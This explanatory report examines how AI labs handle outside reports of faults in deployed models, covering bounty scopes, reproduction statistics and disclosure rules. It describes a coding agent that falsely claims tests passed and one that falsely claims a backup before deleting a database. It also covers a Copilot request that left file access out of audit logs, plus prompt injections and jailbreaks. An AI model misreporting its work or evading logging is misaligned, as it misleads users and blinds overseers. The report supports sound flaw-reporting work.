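# How AI labs handle outside researchers who report suspected anomalies in deployed models

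## What an outside report is, and why it is hard to confirm

An outside report is a message in which someone outside an AI company tells it about a suspected problem in one of its released models. Companies test large language models before releasing them through chat products, programming interfaces (APIs) and other firms' software, but people outside still find behaviour that the tests missed. For example, a model may leak private data, claim to have done work it never did, flatter its users, or get worse from one week to the next. Developers have sometimes fixed the model and published a long explanation, sometimes fixed it and said almost nothing, and sometimes not replied at all.

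Security researchers and vendors settled most of the conventions for outside reports about ordinary software long ago. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults, consulted 49 experts, and concluded that AI reporting is decades behind software reporting. This is partly for organisational reasons and partly because of how the models work.

### One report, stage by stage

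In early July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer at the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a feature of his firm's product when he noticed gaps in the audit log that records which files people open in Microsoft 365, including files that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, opens for them. Sometimes Copilot summarised a document and the log did not record it. Korman found that he could cause this at will by asking Copilot to leave out the link to the file. An employee about to leave with company documents could have done the same. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes the same mechanism.

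After someone submits a report like his, the company acknowledges it and triages it, deciding whether to investigate, redirect or close it. Investigators then reproduce the behaviour under their own conditions, find the cause and fix it. The last steps are an answer to the reporter and publication. Korman submitted his report on 4 July through the Microsoft Security Response Center's portal, and on 7 July its status changed to "reproducing". When he returned on 10 July to add evidence, Copilot already behaved differently, and he began to fear that Microsoft would claim it could not reproduce a fault it had just repaired. He asked what was going on, and the status moved to "develop" without an explanation.

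On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Microsoft had rated the problem "important", one step below "critical", and so would not give it a CVE number, the identifier used to catalogue security vulnerabilities. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers. Korman does not explain the cause of the problem in his account. He learnt afterwards that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, had disclosed the same behaviour a year earlier.

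This account comes from one side, a firm with a product to sell. Microsoft said it didn't issue a number because the fix would reach customers automatically and they had nothing to install. That reasoning makes sense for future access, but a hospital that relies on the log to meet its legal duties also needs to know whether last spring's entries are complete, and Microsoft offered no information about that.

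Fixes also don't always last. Datadog Security Labs reported in September 2025 that Copilot Studio, a related Microsoft product, failed to log four kinds of administrative action. All four appeared in the log in an October retest, but two of them later stopped appearing consistently again.

### Who reports, and the terms they use

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, sort evaluators by their distance from the developer: first parties work for it, second parties work under contract to it, and third parties have no contract with it at all. Korman was a third party, and so are most of the people in the chapters that follow. They differ a good deal in what they can see:

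- Academics may watch many models at once. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 API endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model) every hour over more than four months.
- Security researchers look for ways in. Hacktron AI, a start-up described by Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, reached a private OpenAI code repository and reported how.
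- Independent investigators work from public traces. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), a group led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt deleted wiki pages to document what OpenAI's agents had posted there.
- Heavy users notice that a familiar tool feels different.
- Affected organisations find the damage on their own machines, as the model-hosting company Hugging Face did in July 2026.

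An outside report starts with an *anomaly*, which is behaviour of a deployed model that an observer thinks departs from what the developer intended or stated, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. A *flaw*, the broadest confirmed category, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy of an AI system. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone could exploit to break a security property, such as the privacy of another user's data. An *incident* is a real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues add *hazard*, a safety engineering term for conditions that may lead to an incident.

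People who classify cases do not always keep these categories apart. The OECD monitor's entry on Copilot, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), has the severity label "AI incident", although the explanation beneath it describes only a possible harm. Under the definitions above, the case is a vulnerability unless somebody used the gap to read files unseen, which is hard to find out when log entries are missing.

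A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, that makes it follow instructions from someone other than its user. A *disclosure programme* is a developer's published rules and address for receiving reports, without payment. A *bug bounty* is a similar programme that pays for valid reports. The *scope* is the list of products and kinds of problem that a programme accepts, which differs between companies. A *safe harbour* is a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. A *post-mortem* is a developer's published account of what went wrong, why, and how it found and fixed the fault.

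### How a model anomaly differs from a software bug

An ordinary program given the same input usually takes the same path, so an engineer who follows the reporter's steps tends either to see the fault or not. A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random. For token *i* with score *z*ᵢ, the probability is

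P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that concentrates the draw on the leading tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. Two people can send the same prompt and get different answers from an unchanged model.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain that the scores also shift slightly depending on which other users' requests are in the same processing batch and which chip handles the request. They sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and found that the scores fluctuated around their averages.

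A low temperature can also hide a real change in the model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that as the temperature T approaches zero, a small change to the model becomes almost undetectable on prompts with one clear winning token, and extremely easy to detect on prompts where two tokens tie for the top score. For example, at T = 0.1, two candidate tokens with equal scores each come up half the time, and raising one score by 0.1 moves the split to 73:27. If one token leads by 1.0, the other appears about once in 22,000 draws, and the same 0.1 shift makes no difference that a user could notice. So getting the usual answer to a familiar prompt at low temperature is very little evidence that the model is unchanged.

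It can also be hard to tell which version of a model answered. Developers retrain models, compress them to save cost (quantisation), rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and move traffic between machines, often without changing the product name. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip, through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Its 2025 report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but at most 0.18% on Amazon's cloud. Two customers could therefore have given conflicting but accurate reports about the same model.

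Some model switches are deliberate. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors divert traffic with signs of risky cyber activity from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. According to a company message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI planned to notify affected users but was not yet doing so. In the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber wrote that he felt the tool become slower and different over an afternoon, turned on logging, and found GPT-5.2 named in the response record. He suspected that the cyber monitors had caused the switch but could not confirm it.

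It is uncertain how common unannounced changes are. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues flagged 37 suspected changes across the 189 endpoints they tested, none of them on OpenAI's 19. They had no ground truth to confirm these changes, and their test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

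Repairing a habit that comes from training also differs from repairing a fault in code. Engineers could fix the misrouting at Anthropic by correcting a faulty piece of logic. A trained habit such as flattery has no such line of code, because billions of numerical weights produce it jointly. Further training typically alters all of them, and training in one domain can change answers in another, so a repair may create a new anomaly elsewhere. Even faults in code can be hard to reproduce. One of Anthropic's three bugs, in a compiler for Google's chips, appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

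The developer holds most of the evidence that could settle such questions, including the weights, version history, routing records and logs. Korman could not illustrate his first accidental sighting because Copilot had truncated his chat history. But the developer cannot see everything either. Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, and the company says this kept its engineers from examining the exchanges they needed.

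### What "could not reproduce" is worth

Suppose a model shows some fault in 2% of its answers to a given prompt. If each attempt is independent, an engineer who tries the prompt ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no fault. Even after 100 attempts, the chance of having seen none is about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰).

| True rate of the fault | Chance of seeing nothing in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 300 attempts |
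|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 92% | 45% | 9% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically zero |

If a fault occurs in 2% of attempts, it takes 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After *n* attempts without a fault, one can rule out, with 95% confidence, fault rates above roughly 3/*n*. Three hundred clean attempts rule out rates much above 1%, but ten rule out only rates above about 25%.

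All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which can be far from true. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. If every message in a conversation goes to the same server, an engineer who makes 100 attempts in one conversation tests only one server. If 0.8% of conversations reach a faulty server, all 100 attempts will miss the fault more than 99% of the time.

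The same arithmetic gives labs good reason to be sceptical. If a model gives bad answers at a steady rate of 2% and 100,000 people each send it 50 prompts, about 1,800 of them will see four or more bad answers, a rate of at least 8%, by chance alone. Some of these people will sincerely report that the model has deteriorated, while the lab won't hear from people who had ordinary luck.

To tell a real rise from a streak, someone has to compare versions. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed on each version is

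n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new fault rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (its power). For a rise from 2% to 4% this comes to about 1,140 runs per version. A jump from 2% to 10% needs only about 140, and a creep from 2% to 3% about 3,800. With 100 runs on each side, a true doubling from 2% would pass unnoticed most of the time.

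A lab can do 1,140 runs in an afternoon. An outsider usually has trouble comparing the new version with the old one, because only the provider can still run the old version once it has been replaced. Researchers who began monitoring before the change have earlier results to compare with. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring with their method costs $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for an earlier technique. Their method needs the model's token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the gateway OpenRouter returned. The tied-token method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the output text, and they ran it on 131 endpoints. Both methods can show that a model's output has changed, but finding out whether it has become worse requires a separate test.

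Security flaws need different treatment, because a low rate is a weak reason to close a report of one. A single documented leak of another user's data is enough proof, however rarely it recurs, and an attacker can keep repeating a trick that works 2% of the time.

### What to send, and what to run

The most useful detail a reporter can add to a claim that a model does X is how many times X happened and in how many attempts. Longpre and Appel ask for this in their proposed report format, along with the system, timestamps, steps to reproduce the behaviour and the policy it violates. The developers whom Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted wanted the model, its version, the access channel (website, API or another company's product) and the reporter's location. Of these details, most existing forms include only the model's name. Longer forms put people off, and reporters in the same consultation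 asked for short ones. The forms in the survey have between 7 and 53 fields.

Some evidence makes the statistics unnecessary. The Codex user's log line contained a time to the microsecond, a response identifier and the name of the model that had answered. An engineer at OpenAI could use those to look up the exact request, whereas a thousand new runs might all have gone to the right model. A good report therefore includes any identifiers the product exposes, the full prompt and settings, and every attempt, including the normal ones. Permission to read the conversation also helps, because privacy limits can restrict the lab's access to it.

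The lab therefore looks up the reported requests first. It then reruns the prompt on the same version, platform and settings, in fresh conversations spread across servers. If the complaint is about a change, it also compares the results with the previous version's. If the anomaly does not appear, the lab can give the reporter a useful answer such as "no occurrence in 300 runs on this version, so the rate is probably below 1%". "Could not reproduce" is less useful on its own, because it might mean three attempts on a different chip.

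### A standard for judging responses

A response is timely if each stage comes quickly, and the stages need to be timed separately because a long silence can follow a quick start. In Korman's case, the status of his report changed after 3 days, and Copilot's behaviour had changed by day 6. He learned on day 29 that the full fix was scheduled for day 44. The official status lagged behind what Microsoft's engineers were doing, so status labels alone are a poor measure of timeliness.

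The fair starting point for measuring a lab's response time is the first report that reached it, with an allowance for how little a vague early complaint may have contained. Anthropic's incident page *Model output quality* (2025) has time-stamped updates from "investigating" to "resolved" on 17 September, and the company moved fast if we count from the first update. But users had begun complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation only late that month.

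OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has headings for detection and triage, for investigation, mitigation and response, and for external reporting, but none for replying to outsiders who report a problem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what a developer intends.

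A credible response gives a cause that others can check, the scope (who was affected, how badly and between which dates), the fix, and any remaining doubt. Microsoft's answer to Korman contained a fix and a severity rating. Anthropic's post-mortem has all four parts, but outsiders can check some more easily than others. The company gave the compiler's engineers a small program that triggers the compiler bug, while its percentages of affected traffic come from its own logs. Anthropic confirmed the bug on one model, Claude Haiku 3.5. It remained unsure about Sonnet 4, where it could not reproduce the bug after a long investigation but rolled the change back anyway.

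## What the labs' published channels accept

Suppose a developer asks an AI coding assistant to run a project's tests before it changes the code. The assistant says it ran the tests and they all passed, but the terminal record shows that it never issued the command. Nobody has attacked anything and no data has leaked, but the developer may release broken code because of that answer and wants to tell the company behind the model. The large labs have several channels for outside reports, and this report is hard to place in nearly all of them, which makes it a useful test of what each channel accepts.

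### OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known channel is its security bug bounty on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs such programmes for companies. In a copy of the rules from November 2025, the excluded hallucinations (false statements that a model generates) include "Getting the model to pretend to be a computer and execute code". That wording doesn't clearly cover a developer who asked a model for real work and got a false account of it. But OpenAI also excludes any report about the content of prompts and responses unless the issue has a directly verifiable effect on the security of a service in scope.

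The developer has to use OpenAI's model behaviour feedback form instead. OpenAI says its researchers can use these reports to improve the model, but it doesn't pay for them. It promises a prompt first response to bounty submissions but gives no reply time for the form. Academics can also send papers on model safety to disclosure@openai.com, and OpenAI may reward them in a few cases. OpenAI has an encrypted form for security incidents, and senders must share the information unconditionally.

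Security reports get a more definite timetable. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge them within three business days, according to its policy on CVE numbers (the catalogue identifiers that Korman's finding never received). It also excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks from this policy, and directs people to unnamed "dedicated channels". OpenAI generally won't reserve a number for a fault on its own servers, which is close to Microsoft's position on Korman's finding, so an accepted report about ChatGPT may never appear in the public catalogue.

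OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that pose a real risk but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Much of it concerns agents, products that take actions for a user, such as browsing the web or handling files. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack an agent, disallowed actions an agent performs at scale on OpenAI's website, and other potentially harmful actions if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. The developer's complaint is about an action the agent did not perform.

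OpenAI will also consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A model's false claim to have backed up a database, just before deleting it, might meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because the developer would have to propose a kind of fix that OpenAI believes such problems seldom have. The company excludes model behaviour from its security bounty because it does not consider these issues discrete bugs that it can fix directly.

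For prompt injections, OpenAI requires that the behaviour be reproducible at least half the time. This makes reports quick to check, because if an attack works half the time, an engineer who tries it five times has only a 3% chance of seeing it fail every time. But the threshold also excludes attacks that matter. For example, text on a web page that hijacks one in twenty visiting agents would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 500 agents if 10,000 read the page. A reporter with such a case could still submit it to the security bounty, and OpenAI's triage teams may move submissions between the two programmes.

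### Anthropic

Anthropic runs its public security bounty on HackerOne. In the May 2026 version, it excludes hallucinations, jailbreaks and harmful content, and asks people to email safety issues, jailbreaks and similar concerns to modelbugbounty@anthropic.com with enough detail to replicate them. On its Transparency Hub, a page about its safety practices, Anthropic gives a different address for the same kinds of concern, usersafety@anthropic.com. Its disclosure policy also listed that address in December 2025. Anthropic does not explain in these policies how the two mailboxes differ.

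A false claim about tests is not obviously a safety issue, so the developer might hesitate to use either channel. The closest match is in Anthropic's usage policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, where Anthropic invites people to report outputs that are "potentially inaccurate, biased or harmful" through the usersafety address or the thumbs-down button in the product.

The button may be more useful to an engineer than it looks. Clicking it can let staff see the exact exchange, which Anthropic's privacy controls might otherwise prevent. An email can only describe the exchange, but it has room for the terminal record, the number of attempts and a request for a reply. A developer who wants an investigation should probably do both, and include the time of the click in the email.

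Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of potential vulnerabilities submitted under its bounty policy within three business days, but it gives no reply time for either mailbox. The Transparency Hub also lists informal contact with the research community as a reporting channel. Such contact can be quick for someone who knows an employee, but it doesn't help most users and may leave no case number or date by which to judge the response.

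### When a reporter may publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask researchers who find vulnerabilities not to disclose them until the company agrees to publication. On Bugcrowd, OpenAI says it aims to give permission within 90 days of receiving a report, which gives researchers a date for following up. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to tell any third party that the vulnerability exists until they have its written confirmation. It points them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines and sets no deadline of its own for that confirmation.

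The developer with the false test result seems free to post the finding at once, because these confidentiality terms cover vulnerabilities and both companies exclude hallucinations from that category. OpenAI does extend its safe harbour to research on model behaviour that follows the same policy, so a cautious researcher might still wait for permission. But when a lab gives no reply time, there is little reason to wait, and a public post may seem faster. Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks already appear on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and attribute this partly to AI developers having two or three separate email addresses for different kinds of report.

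### Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Huawei

Google opened a dedicated reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, although Google encourages researchers to report them by other means. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, write that Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them, and directs content violations to separate channels.

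Both descriptions could be right if Google rejects reports showing only that planted text changed an answer, but pays when the text causes something worse, such as a leak of private data. A researcher would have to read the rules closely to work that out. In TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, two Google security managers admit that the scope of the company's earlier AI rewards also "wasn't always clear". Under either description, the false test result is a content issue, which Google wants to hear about but won't pay for.

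*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and quotes several of them, including Microsoft's and Meta's. Microsoft publishes a separate table of severity ratings for AI systems, with worked definitions. One covers inputs that lead to "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output from the model". The false test result is unexpected, but it followed an ordinary request and may not recur when the developer repeats the request. Meta excludes some issues because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". That would rule out a fault that appears in 2% of attempts, however well the developer had documented them.

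Piao and colleagues list Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI models, among the companies whose policies do not mention AI vulnerabilities. A researcher can still write to Huawei, but has no guidance on whether the company will treat the report as valid. DeepSeek is also in the sample, but the study's main text does not describe its terms or xAI's.

### What the bounties pay for

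The public programmes exclude jailbreaks in general, but two of the labs pay large sums for one kind. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) accepts only universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across a wide range of prompts) that extract detailed information on biological threats. Researchers apply to join, and Anthropic gives those it accepts a set of harmful questions and free access to a model with its current safeguards. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they need Anthropic's express permission to discuss their jailbreaks outside the programme, even after Anthropic has fixed them. OpenAI has a similar application-only programme for biology and doubled its reward in 2026.

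OpenAI wants reports to its Safety Bug Bounty to describe severe, consistently reproducible problems and recommend clear mitigations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Its security bug bounty pays far more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of the payout ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average in the latest revision.

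| Programme | What earns the top reward | Maximum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | An exceptional critical vulnerability | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Help Net Security |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, model safety | A new universal jailbreak on biological threats | $35,000 | Anthropic |
| Google, AI products | A security flaw in an AI product | $20,000 or $30,000, depending on the account | SecurityWeek, TechRadar |
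| OpenAI, safety | A severe, reproducible flaw with proposed mitigations | $7,500 | SecurityWeek |

Typical payments are much smaller than these maximums. A few days after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, DIGIT found two rewarded reports on Bugcrowd, with an average payment of $500. The security bounty's average over the previous three months was about $591. That was before OpenAI raised its security rewards, so the security average has probably gone up.

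The biology programmes weaken the argument that model behaviour can't fit into a bounty. A jailbreak is no more a discrete bug than a hallucination is, yet Anthropic pays for jailbreaks without needing a particular line of code to repair. It made them gradable by fixing a set of questions and scoring the answers against an internal rubric for detail and accuracy. A lab could do something similar for cases where an agent falsely claims to have done work. Graders can check the execution log to see whether a command ran, which is easier than checking most other statements a model makes. A bounty could then reward researchers who find a set of ordinary tasks on which an agent makes false claims above a stated rate. None of the five programmes in the table offers this. Since the grading would be feasible, the reason seems to be how the labs rank the harms.

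### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues built their sample from the market research firm Gartner's lists of products in nine AI-related categories. The merged lists covered 264 companies, from makers of large models to sellers of data science tools. They looked for each company's policy on the bounty platforms, in web search results, and in *security.txt* files, where website owners post instructions for reporting security problems. They then checked the company's own site. They also compared archived versions of the policies and identified 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025.

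Ninety-six of the vendors (36%) published no reporting channel. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% ran disclosure programmes without payment, and 21 companies gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities in their policies. Model providers did better, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel.

The researchers extracted 140 mentions of particular kinds of AI vulnerability from those 48 policies and noted whether the vendor accepted each one. The paper's percentages are slightly inconsistent (hallucination is 17% in one place and 14% in another), so the counts are safer to use.

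| Kind of problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of a security goal, such as data access or authorisation | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its weights) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The numbers are small enough that one or two revised policies would change the lower rows substantially, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is large. Among the 264 companies sampled, the researchers found only one that explicitly accepts reports of hallucinations, which is how most vendors would classify the false test result.

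The wording of a report may affect whether a lab accepts it. Text hidden in a web page that makes an assistant reveal another customer's file is a prompt injection, which four policies exclude. It is also unauthorized data access, which is accepted by all nine policies that mention the subject. A reporter therefore does better to describe the effect first and the technique afterward. The developer could try this too if the assistant had falsely claimed to have removed a leaked password from the code, but a vendor could answer that its own systems were never at risk.

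Piao and colleagues found some kind of commitment on response times in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of the others. By those shares, about 68 of the 264 vendors, roughly a quarter, tell reporters anything about when to expect an answer. Some of these commitments are hard to hold a vendor to. One vendor gives 90 days, and another says it will respond "as soon as possible".

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

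- *Proactive* vendors (46) explain how they treat AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly add AI products or attack types to an existing list. The other eight, OpenAI among them, keep model issues out of the formal programme but offer another address.
- *Silent* vendors (115) have a channel but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
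- *Restrictive* vendors (103) either refuse AI reports or have no channel.

The last label is somewhat misleading, because 96 of those 103 companies have no channel and only seven expressly refuse AI reports. One of the seven, the Brazilian bank Nubank, calls its exclusion temporary. OpenAI's place among the back channels is out of date, since the researchers' data end in August 2025 and OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026.

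All of these findings describe what companies have written, and companies can act better or worse than their policies suggest. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent, although its policy does not mention AI vulnerabilities. By contrast, Piao and colleagues recall that Boucher and colleagues got little response when they told makers of commercial language systems about an attack that used invisible characters. Most of those companies had not fixed the problem at the time. The study also can't show what happens in private bounty programmes or in a lab's internal testing.

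### Reasons for keeping the scope narrow

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors give for excluding AI problems. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that the behaviour could not be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they had no way to patch the problem.

Some of these reasons apply to the false test result better than others. The result affects the developer's project rather than the lab's systems, so a security team may not count it as an impact. Amazon makes this distinction when it describes some content issues as matters of responsible AI use with "no clear application security impact". Whether the lab can reproduce the false result depends on how often it occurs and how many times the lab is willing to try. The claim that the model behaved as expected is the weakest of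 these reasons, because people who use a coding agent rely on it to report accurately what it did.

Google argues more specifically that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete defence may be infeasible. The point about sessions is reasonable when a person tricks a chatbot into swearing, but less convincing when an agent acts on shared files, because the results affect other people.

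The study's title comes from another of Google's statements, that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". Piao and colleagues cite it as an example of how vendors justify excluding content problems. But in a March 2025 copy of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google uses the sentence to explain why it handles abuse reports differently from security bugs. It says that it often shouldn't disable a feature that people can abuse, and should add protections against abuse at scale. Google set up the programme to receive these reports, and it accepts any abuse risk in the services that its main reward programme covers.

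The labs have good reason to *pay* for only a narrow range of findings. Anyone can get a false statement out of a language model in a few minutes, and a bounty on each one would buy thousands of examples of a weakness the lab already knows about. The labs also have good reason to sort reports by the skills needed to answer them, because a security engineer who can close a hole in a server usually can't retrain a model. OpenAI makes this point when it says that a report in the right place reaches the researchers who can use it.

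Neither reason explains why reports in the other queue get no receipt and no reply time. A lab can decline to pay for the developer's report and still acknowledge it within three days, as OpenAI aims to do for security reports and Anthropic promises to. The work involved would depend on the number of reports, which neither company publishes for its feedback form or mailboxes. A company with millions of users could not practically answer every complaint personally, but it could send automatic receipts with little effort and reserve human replies for reports that come with logs and a count of attempts.

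The low status of these queues is more worrying because vendors' policies don't match what people complain about publicly. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as reportable vulnerabilities. The database over-represents failures that make news, and vendors may fix security faults without anyone hearing of them, so the real gap is probably smaller. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track safety complaints through a dedicated mechanism and share data with outside researchers, but they don't conclude that bounties should cover all these problems.

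### Proposals for a common channel

In addition to their standard report format, Longpre and Appel propose rules of conduct for researchers, and disclosure programmes at each developer that cover a broad range of flaws and protect those who report them in good faith. They also want shared infrastructure to pass a report to every company that the flaw affects. Researchers would then have an official place to report a finding like the false test result, whether or not it involved security. The standard format would also help developers, since reports would give the same details in the same order.

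FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems belonging to AI developers, incident databases and security bodies. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of the experts worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers in the group tested the FLARE-AI prototype by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

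Longpre and colleagues identified five problems with the existing systems:

- *Finding the channel.* Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, or which route applied to which flaw.
- *Knowing what is in scope.* Some systems take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and they classify harms in incompatible ways.
- *Supplying the right details.* Most forms leave out details that developers need, such as the model version.
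- *Sharing the report.* Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so someone whose finding affects five models may have to file it five times.
- *Handling illegal material.* A person who finds that a model produces sexual images of children may break the law by keeping the evidence. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on this.

In the same comparison, OpenAI's Bugcrowd form for security reports has four required fields, while its form for reporting content has six to nine. The security form also has a path to public disclosure and some coordination with other organisations, and the content form has neither. Neither form allows anonymous reports, and only three of the 12 systems compared do.

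The FLARE-AI form has eight steps. A reporter first answers a few classification questions, and the answers determine which later fields appear. The full form has 17 to 30 fields, six of them compulsory, as a compromise between what reporters and developers wanted. At the end, the software produces a standard machine-readable report. The reporter can either only download it or also send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

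All flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents are in scope, so the developer could file the false test result without first deciding whether it was a safety issue. If the same fault appeared in assistants from two companies, one submission could go to both.

Longpre and colleagues expect the system to speed up repairs. Their comparison, consultation and prototype trials offer evidence on whether people can complete the form and whether it collects what recipients want. They do not measure whether a lab answers a FLARE-AI report sooner than an email. To find out, someone would need to send comparable reports by both routes and record when the lab acknowledged each one, first gave a substantive reply and fixed the problem. Until a lab commits to a reply time for reports about model behaviour, it can put a well-structured report in the same queue as feedback-form submissions.

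## Legal protection for researchers and legal duties of labs

Many tests that reveal flaws in a model break rules the researcher accepted when opening an account. To show that a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm, for example, a researcher has to ask for them, which the company's usage policy may forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers prohibited jailbreaks and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, even in good-faith research. A company can enforce those terms by closing the account or going to court.

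### What a researcher risks

Companies are known to have penalized AI researchers by closing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most. Longpre and colleagues kept most of the details private to protect the researchers, so nobody else can judge whether the companies had good reasons. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of their co-authors, who had reported with Gary Marcus that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

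Researchers who are banned often lose an account they need for other work, and without it they can't check whether the company has fixed the flaw they reported. They may also struggle to get their case considered. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. That total covers all banned accounts, so it doesn't show how often researchers lose access. But at that volume, staff can hardly study the intent behind each account, and a researcher's test prompts can look just like an attacker's.

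A lab could sue a researcher under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows a company to sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows it to sue someone who gets around a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. It is unclear how either law applies to prompts, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal analysis is complicated. For example, a person who types a jailbreak into their own paid account has permission to use the service, but not for that purpose.

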